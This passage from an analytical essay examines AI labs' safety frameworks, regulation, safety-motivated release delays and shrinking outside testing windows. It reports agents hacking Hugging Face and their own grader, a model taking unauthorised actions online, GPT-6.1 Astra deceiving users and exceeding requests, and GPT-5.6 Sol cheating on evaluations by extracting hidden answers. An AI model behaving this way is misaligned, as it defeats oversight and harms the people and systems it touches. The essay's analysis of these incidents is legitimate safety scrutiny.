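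The framework had some effect here. It gave OpenAI a reason to warn the public about an unreleased model, and the monitoring was expensive. But OpenAI was rewriting its rules while deciding how to apply the strictest of them for the first time. It may have learned from experience that the rules needed to be tougher, but a company under commercial pressure could equally use a rewrite to make them easier to meet.

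### Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". In its first framework, published in May 2024, the company promised to test models for early warnings and to draw up a response plan if one appeared, but it left most of the plan's contents open. It said the science was at an early stage and that it expected the framework to change. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the labs' safety practices, called the framework "weak and unambitious" in the title of a post that month.

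In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind recommended a standard of security for each capability level and said that adopting some precautions might depend on its competitors. A critic can object that this promises little, because the company only recommends measures to itself and makes even that depend on others. But Google DeepMind is harder to accuse of breaking its word than Anthropic, because it never made as strong a promise.

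In September 2025 the company expanded the framework. It added a capability level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own, and extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research. So frameworks don't always get weaker. The labs have extended them to new dangers and added more reporting, even as they have made their most demanding promises conditional on what their rivals do.

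### Outside gradings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned for a pause in 2023, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on eight companies, using 35 indicators in six areas, and a panel of independent experts graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including xAI and Meta, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI much more capable than people.

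The order of the grades fits Anthropic's claim to be more careful than its rivals, but its lead over OpenAI was small. The grades came before Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause and before OpenAI reached its first Critical threshold. They rely heavily on what companies disclose, so a lab can improve its grade by publishing more about the same practices.

Disclosure matters even more in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored 16 companies on their public behaviour. Their detailed scoring sheet was based on eight voluntary promises that the Biden administration had persuaded leading AI companies to make in 2023, on matters such as outside testing and security. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights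 from theft was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero in that area.

A company that scores zero might have good security and not disclose it, but the public can't tell an undisclosed safeguard from a missing one.

### What the law now enforces

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version with their reasons within 30 days. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, send it regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and protect whistleblowers. The law comes close to making some safety-washing illegal, because it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a company is following its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

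The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company large enough to face the full duties. SB 53 doesn't set a level of risk at which a company must stop. It also lets a company weaken its framework as long as it does so openly, so Anthropic could have made all of its revisions under this law.

The labs have also separated their legal duties from their better-known promises. Anthropic describes version 3.0 of its policy as voluntary and leaves the requirements of laws such as SB 53 to other documents. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to cover its duties under the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, and said its Preparedness Framework included practices that go beyond the law. A company that breaks one of these extra promises therefore may not have broken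 the framework that California enforces, although misleading the public about that promise could still be illegal.

The European rules go further on paper. The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic" risks of the most capable models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

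Harmful manipulation is one of the risks the code requires companies to assess, and it appears in the contents list of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. So OpenAI's legal framework includes a risk similar to the one it had removed from its voluntary framework a year earlier.

Companies that sign the code also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This resembles the promise that Anthropic withdrew in February 2026, and it has no general exception for a company that fears falling behind. But each company proposes its own standard of acceptable risk, so how much the rule restrains them will depend on whether the Commission is willing to reject lax standards.

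## Models held back for safety reasons

Since 2022 AI labs have delayed, restricted or cancelled several models and given safety as the reason. These decisions are better evidence than a framework's promises, because holding back a finished model can cost a lab customers. Four tests help to tell real caution from the other reasons a launch can slip:

1. Did the lab write down beforehand what would make it wait?
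2. Did it bear a cost while its rivals moved ahead?
3. Is there evidence besides the lab's word?
4. Did the wait end when the safeguard was ready, or when a rival released a similar model?

No framework foresees every danger, so a delay that really was for safety can fail some of these tests. A lab that is short of chips can pass some while falsely citing safety, because launching late loses it sales whatever reason it gives. It therefore also helps to check whether a chip shortage, a disappointing model, legal pressure or a wish for publicity would explain the same dates.

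### Claude in 2022 and OpenAI's open-weight model in 2025

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but kept it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. No lab had a safety framework yet, so Anthropic's leaders held the model back at their own discretion. The company later said they were mainly worried about speeding up the race between labs.

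There is decent evidence that Anthropic had something to release. In April 2022, more than seven months before ChatGPT appeared, it published research on a chat assistant trained on human feedback, with up to 52 billion parameters. Anthropic probably gave up a lot by waiting, though few people in 2022 expected a chatbot to become so popular. But the company was little more than a year old and sold no products, so it might have been slow to launch anyway.

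Anthropic began deploying Claude after its rival OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), it explained that it did so because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This would look bad if the company had been waiting for a safeguard. But if it was trying not to reveal what a chatbot could do, waiting longer was pointless once ChatGPT was out.

OpenAI's delay in the summer of 2025 was shorter and required less sacrifice. The company was preparing an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, and Sam Altman postponed it twice. In June he said the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. On 11 July, about a week before the new date, he said OpenAI needed to run extra safety tests because it could not take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, on 5 August.

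OpenAI's researchers imitated an attacker by training the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They found that it still fell short of the "High" threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. Outside experts reviewed the method. The framework set the standard for judging the model, but Altman chose to delay the launch before anyone had reported a model above the threshold.

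OpenAI gives this kind of model away, so a few weeks' delay cost it little revenue. OpenAI had already postponed the release once for a reason unrelated to safety. On the day of the second postponement, the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2, which gave OpenAI a commercial reason to keep improving its own. Nobody has shown that this was the real reason for the delay, and three and a half weeks is a plausible length for a round of tests.

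### Anthropic's Mythos models

By late February 2026, Anthropic's staff were using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 7 April the company announced the model but gave access only to selected partners, including large technology and security companies, so they could fix their software before attackers had a comparable tool. Models of this class became generally available in June.

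Anthropic said in the system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction. So the lab with the best-known framework made its most expensive decision to hold back a model on its executives' judgement, weeks after they had withdrawn the policy's promise to pause. Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that the company held back a valuable model when no rule forced it to. But executives could also lift such a restriction at their own discretion.

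Government testing supported the company's claim that the model was dangerous. In April, Britain's AI Security Institute found that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network from start to finish. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that in another test the institute deliberately gave internet access to a later model of the same class, Claude Mythos 5, which then took unauthorised actions on the live internet.

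No outsider has checked Amodei's estimate that the restriction used up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic also gave up less than it would have by withholding the model from everyone. Its own researchers could use the model, and some of the selected partners were among its biggest potential customers. The hold therefore limited sales more than research, which is a weakness if the main danger is AI speeding up the development of its successors.

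Two other explanations are plausible. A very large model is expensive to run, so a company short of computing power might have wanted to start with a few customers anyway. The restriction also made the model famous in the months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and some people suspected a stunt. But Anthropic had said in April that before releasing the model more widely, it would develop safeguards against misuse and try them out on a less powerful model. The June date fits that plan, though rivals' models had also improved by then, and the dates alone can't show which mattered more.

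### The Hugging Face incident and GPT-6 Astra

During an internal cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to investigate, thought the agents were chasing a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In this kind of training, a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward, and sometimes it learns to cheat. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the pause as the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

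Meanwhile OpenAI was testing a new model, Astra. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches this threshold if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

- find unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-defended real systems, and build working attacks on them
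- devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal

OpenAI published that threshold in April 2025, 16 months before it had a model that might meet it. This is the clearest case of a lab writing down a trigger in advance.

OpenAI's response was narrower than the halt in development that the framework requires at this level. On 7 August it announced that it was pausing the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, and it listed those controls. The framework requires a halt only until the company has specified its safeguards, so one could argue that OpenAI met the requirement almost as soon as it arose.

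It is also hard to say how much the framework contributed, because the Hugging Face incident happened at nearly the same time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, gave both developments as reasons for slowing down. The company told reporters that day that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* said that the pause had followed the incident and was meant to harden the training systems. Most likely, the incident prompted the training pause and the threshold shaped how OpenAI handled Astra, but the company's statements don't clearly separate the two.

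OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, and began releasing it to businesses on 3 September, 28 days after the first warning. Outsiders don't know how long the release was delayed, because the planned date was never clear, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). A White House official confirmed to Axios that OpenAI had told the administration about the delay.

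OpenAI published some evidence that its safeguards had improved during the wait. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with a cyberattack, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set a trap modelled on the Hugging Face incident. It gave each model very hard hacking tasks to see whether it would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and a model can behave better in a trap than in real use, but these were at least tests that Astra could have failed.

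OpenAI was under commercial pressure to finish quickly. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative in the race, and reported its claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models. Even so, OpenAI limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of testers, so the threshold did at least narrow the release.

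Anthropic slowed down at about the same time. After disclosing three incidents of its own in July, it suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. Mills and Sabin report that around 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and that product teams stopped building new features. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before going back. No threshold in Anthropic's policy had required any of this. Shortly before, the company had argued that it did not need to pause immediately as long as its safety guardrails held.

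The two companies paused within weeks of each other, so each lost less ground than it would have by pausing alone. Both were preparing to sell shares, and Nolan observed that they seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left. The race to the top predicts roughly this behaviour, but two companies that only wanted to look careful would behave the same way. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the pauses as a first step but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable and verifiable limits, "not just ad-hoc decisions to slow down".

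In September, Amodei gave the incident as one of his two reasons for slowing the whole industry. He described a swarm of agents that sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that in six to twelve months an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He argued that every leading lab should act as if the incident had happened to it.

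This suggests the labs were sincere, since other companies were investigating the breach and OpenAI could not have invented it, but it reflects less well on their foresight. Roon, an anonymous commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses but suggested that next time the labs should act before an "absurd loss of control" rather than after.

### GPT-6.1 Astra, cancelled before launch

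OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had scrapped the launch. OpenAI confirmed the report later that day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked without checking with them. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*.

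OpenAI's managers set the standard and judged that the model had failed it, but the company had not published a threshold for how much deception was too much. Deception is not one of the three dangers that the Preparedness Framework tracks, although a deceptive model could make it harder for OpenAI to meet the framework's requirements for safeguards. The company had given some public warning of a stricter standard in August, when it said that it would require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and that it needed an approach extending beyond the framework.

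OpenAI's customers already had new models when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) notes that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September and two more GPT-6 models the week before the cancellation. But OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 to be much better at working without human help, which is what businesses pay for, and it had spent money training a model it could not sell.

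Poor performance is a more plausible explanation here than in the other cases, because this model's safety problem was also a performance problem. Few businesses want an assistant that lies to them and uses their apps without permission. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk might well have withheld the same model to protect its reputation. The cancellation therefore shows that OpenAI's tests can stop a launch, but not that OpenAI would put safety first if it conflicted with what customers wanted.

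A publicity stunt seems less likely, because OpenAI confirmed the news only after a newspaper had reported it. But companies sometimes leak stories that suit them, and the timing was convenient, since OpenAI and its competitors signed the White House's voluntary commitments the next day. The Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) attributed the delay to concerns raised by OpenAI's researchers and described it as part of a wider effort by the company to slow down. If that is accurate, staff raised a problem and managers acted on it, but the account comes from OpenAI.

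OpenAI soon had a replacement. It published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November and released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, between two and a half and seven weeks after the October date it had planned for GPT-6.1. The card has a section on a form of deception, so OpenAI at least tested the new model for the kind of fault that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. On 18 November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

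### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several restrictions at once in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. News reports sometimes ran them together, but they affected different stages of a model's life:

- Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights.
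- It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests.
- It had limited its own staff's use of one new model while it strengthened monitoring.
- As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable.
- It was moving more than 100 people from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved.

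CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic paused the release because the classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. This is more specific than a general appeal to caution, but he did not publish the standard. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, and that it might extend this pretraining delay if it was not satisfied by January. The pretraining delay has the same weakness, since Anthropic will decide what counts as satisfactory.

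The Responsible Scaling Policy did not clearly require any of these steps either. Amodei cited neither of the two situations in which the policy still promises a delay. As with Mythos, Anthropic's leaders held back more than their written rules required.

Amodei said the pretraining delay was proactive and that no security incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions rumours from that weekend that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts dismissed them. If such a discovery did influence the decision, the safety motive would be stronger than Amodei admitted, but his account of it would be wrong.

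Readers of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, offered more mundane explanations for the delay. One asked whether it was safety-washing, since Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend its time and computing power on the later stages of training anyway. Another noted that the six weeks would end around when the new Congress took its seats. Democrats had promised to make AI regulation a priority after winning the House, so Anthropic had good reason to look responsible in January.

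The suggestion about the training cycle is the more damaging one, and outsiders can't rule it out. A lab that pauses a pretraining run can use the chips to serve customers, finish existing models or run experiments, so it loses less than readers might assume from the headline. The staff transfers are harder to explain this way, because a company that only wanted publicity would not need to take senior people off the teams that build its products. A third commenter thought such a public announcement would be risky to fake, since somebody inside would blow the whistle. METR's staff, who now work inside Anthropic, are in a better position than any commenter to find out whether the run was otherwise ready to start.

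Anthropic makes little secret of wanting publicity, and its race-to-the-top theory requires other labs to notice what it does. Nolan reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is some evidence that investors did not expect the delay to be very expensive, although many other things affect a single morning's price.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and about 70% of a two-month lead. It is about a quarter of a six-month lead and about an eighth of a twelve-month lead.

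These fractions are based on the assumption that starting a training run six weeks late makes the finished model six weeks late. The real delay is probably shorter, because researchers keep working in the meantime and can begin the run in January with better methods than they had in November. OpenAI had also lost a similar amount of time to its own safety problems that autumn, as one of the LessWrong commenters pointed out, so the delay may have set Anthropic back less relative to its competitors than the fractions suggest.

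The pauses were still in force in early December, so nobody could yet say what would end them. Anthropic's explanation will look much stronger if it resumes because it has better classifiers and security it can describe, preferably with METR's agreement. If it resumes within days of a rival's big launch and has little to report, the sceptics on LessWrong will have had good reason to question that explanation.

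### Lifland's objection

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, accepts that the steps are real and thinks they fall far short. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he estimates how much each would delay the arrival of dangerous AI. His group uses a model of how AI speeds up AI research, and tracks two milestones. One is an AI that can do research as well as the best humans, which would fully automate AI development. The other is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work. His median estimates are:

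| Step | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to impose | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect.

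A 14-day wait can achieve more than a six-week delay because it applies to each new model that advances the frontier. The delay happens only once, and Anthropic's other research continues during it. The wait stops the company from immediately using its best system to build the next one, which slows the whole process if AI does much of the research. Most of the benefit therefore depends on Anthropic continuing what it calls an experiment during the period when dropping it would be most tempting.

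These numbers are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on assumptions about how fast AI will improve itself. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The estimates also leave out part of what Anthropic hopes to gain, because better security could prevent the theft of a model even if the delay did not change the date of any milestone.

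Lifland's two or three days are also consistent with Amodei's "very substantial". Amodei is measuring what Anthropic gives up against its competitors, while Lifland is measuring how much time the world gains before dangerous AI arrives. A lab can give up a lot and gain the world very little time, especially if its rivals carry on.

Their deeper disagreement is about how much time is needed. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which is longer than America's lead over China and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate one. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as America could without losing. By Lifland's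 estimates, Anthropic's steps gain only weeks, far less than Amodei's year or two.

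## How testing time has changed, and models released before the safety work was done

Testing time is a rough check on the critics' claim that safety programmes mostly describe releases without changing them. If labs set the launch date first and fit safety tests into the time left, that time would probably shrink as competition gets tougher, whereas if the launch depends on the tests, they should take as long as they need.

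The ideal measure would be the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Labs seldom publish the date they finished a model, and that date is hard to define because they keep adjusting the model until shortly before launch. The best public substitute is how long outside testers had access.

### GPT-4 as a baseline

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022 and released the model in March 2023. Testers had six months with it, according to an April 2025 Financial Times story that Goldbach (2025) reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time*. One tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

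GPT-4 may be a misleading baseline, though, because OpenAI was still working on the product during those months. Fortune (2023) described them as six months of fine-tuning for both safety and ease of use. *GPT-4′s release was delayed by ~8 months*, a LessWrong post, suggests that OpenAI may have needed that long to turn a raw language model into a useful one, rather than holding back a finished model for testing. It says that a version from some months before the launch was noticeably worse than the public release. If OpenAI did need the time for that work, the safety testing ran alongside it and may have delayed the launch very little.

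### Outside testers' access since then

The table below mostly follows miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled that list from public documents, and miclchen spot-checked it. Besides METR, the testers include the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), its American counterpart CAISI, and SecureBio, which studies biological risks.

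| Model | Release | Time that outside testers had before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | "A number of weeks", possibly running past the launch |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About two and a half months, with changing versions |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR: 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR: about a week for most of its work |
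| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR: 7 days, with an earlier version |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | 15 days or three weeks, depending on the document; under a week for some testers |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR: first access four weeks before launch, three weeks of work |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | British AISI: first access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR: two weeks |
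| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | British AISI: 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | British AISI: 3 working days; CAISI: one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days |

Testing time had already fallen steeply by September 2024, when METR had only six days with o1-preview. That was seven months before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. Since then, outside testers have usually had between three working days and three weeks, with no steady trend. The European Union's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. Of the models released after GPT-4o, only GPT-5 has a documented testing period that long.

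These figures cover only models whose testing time was disclosed, so they may not be typical. They also measure only outsiders' access, and the labs' own staff can test a model for much longer.

A shorter window can allow as much testing if the tests are faster. OpenAI told METR on 11 November 2025 which version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was final. A day later it warned that a bug might have spoiled the results so far. METR collected its main results after that warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November, which would have been impossible without largely automated tests. But the schedule left METR very little time to investigate anything surprising in the final version.

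Testing can also start earlier. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described a new alignment evaluation that could block even the company's own staff from using the model. Tests of that kind may finish long before outsiders get access. Governments also do some testing in private. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both had to go through a voluntary federal review, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), but its details were not public.

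Some new models are small improvements on models the lab has already examined. Anthropic made this argument in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which it judged no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, a model already on general release. It makes sense to spend less time testing such a model than testing GPT-4, which was far ahead of anything the public had used.

This evidence doesn't show whether a worrying test result has ever changed a launch date. Finding out would require the planned launch date, test results and actual launch date for many models from several labs. The list behind the table doesn't include that comparison, and labs rarely publish their planned launch dates. The known delays, such as those of Anthropic's Mythos models and GPT-6.1 Astra, aren't enough to settle the question because they leave out cases where a lab found a problem and launched on time.

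### GPT-4o's week of tests

The most detailed insider account concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. The launch was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework.

OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the company had invited employees to a launch party before the framework's tests began. The staff squeezed the tests into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

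A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, defended the testing. He said a week had been enough to complete it, and that his team had spent the previous weeks rehearsing and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities. But he agreed that the timing was squeezed and that OpenAI should not do it that way again. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, denied that the company had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future.

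OpenAI's leaders had also agreed in April that if the tests turned up anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a reasonable precaution, and it meant the tests could have changed which version customers received. It also meant the company could keep its launch date whatever the tests found.

Many employees had expected the model to pass, so more testing time might not have changed the decision. But the order of events is hard to reconcile with a framework that was supposed to determine whether OpenAI could launch.

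OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), its full report on the model's risks, on 8 August, 87 days after the launch. People were already using the main product while outside experts continued testing until late June, though some of that testing may have concerned features that OpenAI had not yet released.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

Eleven months after GPT-4o's release, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that competition had made it less thorough. Some testers were getting less than a week with o3, a new reasoning model. One of them called this "reckless" and said testing had been more thorough when the technology mattered less.

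OpenAI replied that automation and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it still tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The table partly supports OpenAI, since at least one outside evaluation of o3 lasted two or three weeks. The newspaper's contrast between months and days was fair for some testers but too stark to apply to all of them.

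One complaint in the story was that OpenAI tested "near-final" versions of its models and then released slightly different ones. OpenAI said the versions were "basically identical".

The more serious complaint was that OpenAI had largely skipped a difficult kind of test. It had promised to customise its models to find out how dangerous somebody could make them, for example by training one on specialised virology data. According to the Financial Times, it had done this only in a limited way, with an older, weaker model. The Decoder noted that the safety report for o3-mini mentioned a fine-tuned GPT-4o solving one biological task but gave no such results for newer models. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company might be underestimating the worst risks as a result.

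OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for such tests and that it was confident in its own methods. It ran a demanding test of this kind on its open-weight model a few months later, so it was evidently able to. According to the o3 system card, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 did not reach the "High" threshold for any of the dangers its framework tracked. That finding is only as reliable as the tests behind it, and skipping a test removes any chance that its result will delay a launch. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, within a week of the newspaper story.

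Very long testing is also hard to reconcile with iterative deployment, which OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends. The argument for learning from real use is persuasive for faults that appear gradually and do limited damage, but it is a poor reason to shorten tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons, since the first real-world evidence could be an attack.

### Models released without a safety report

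Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. It published a six-page card three weeks later. Google had promised at the Seoul summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks, and had made similar promises to the White House.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that he saw two possible explanations. Google might not have finished its safety tests before the launch, or it might have adopted a policy of withholding finished results until the model reached all its users. The first would mean that Google released a model before the safety work was done, which is more dangerous than a failure to disclose results. Transformer pointed out that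 without a card, the public couldn't tell whether Google had done any safety evaluations.

Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) said the company would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after general availability. Google published a longer report in late June. By then people had been using the preview for about three months, and Google had offered it widely to American college students.

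In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust". Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, quotes the company's reply that Britain's AISI and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5. That makes it more likely that Google had done some serious testing, but the company did not say when the tests took place, as the lawmakers had asked it to. They had also asked for a definition of "deployment" that would include previews. That definition would be an improvement, because a model's dangers don't depend on whether the company calls it a preview.

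OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no safety report with GPT-4.1 in April 2025. It said the model was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini beat it on many benchmarks. This is partly reasonable, since a weaker model should generally be less able to help with a catastrophe. But OpenAI also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, for which it had published a full system card. And a model that scores lower on benchmarks can still be easier to trick. Anthropic could have used the same excuse for Claude Opus 5, which was not its most capable model, but it published a system card.

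Elon Musk's xAI probably had the longest delay of 2025 between releasing a model and publishing its model card. It launched Grok 4 on 9 July, presenting it as the best model in the world, and published the card six weeks later, on 20 August. In the meantime, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advised xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results. OpenAI had taken twice as long to publish a card for GPT-4o.

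Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with more than a certain amount of computation to publish a report when they deploy a new one. Failing to publish one, which in 2025 broke only a voluntary promise, can now break the law. The law does not set a minimum length for the testing.

### Short notice in 2026

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the shortest outside tests in the table. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Apollo said that the experiments it wanted would take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, ten days after supplying the second version.

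Anthropic also admitted, five days after launching this model, that it was becoming hard to rule out a dangerous level of ability at AI research. Such a difficult judgement seems to call for more outside testing than usual. Anthropic's own staff had more time with the model, and the company disclosed Apollo's refusal in the system card, so it did not falsely imply that Apollo had approved the model. But the refusal does not seem to have delayed the launch.

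A longer testing window might not solve the problem METR (2026) had in measuring the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from June. A time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

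METR did not consider any of its figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not at OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI. It was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But it warned that later models might learn to hide misbehaviour better, and that ordinary pre-launch tests could not check for this. Checking would require deep access to a lab's internal systems.

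METR disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, although METR made no changes to its conclusions at the company's request. It also told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. A lab that cites such a test as proof of independent scrutiny would be claiming more for it than the tester does.

### Claude Opus 4

Claude Opus 4 is the strongest evidence that safety frameworks do more than describe releases. Anthropic launched it on 22 May 2025 under ASL-3 protections, although it had not established that the model had reached the ASL-3 threshold for help with weapons. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company said only that it could not rule this out, and called the measures precautionary.

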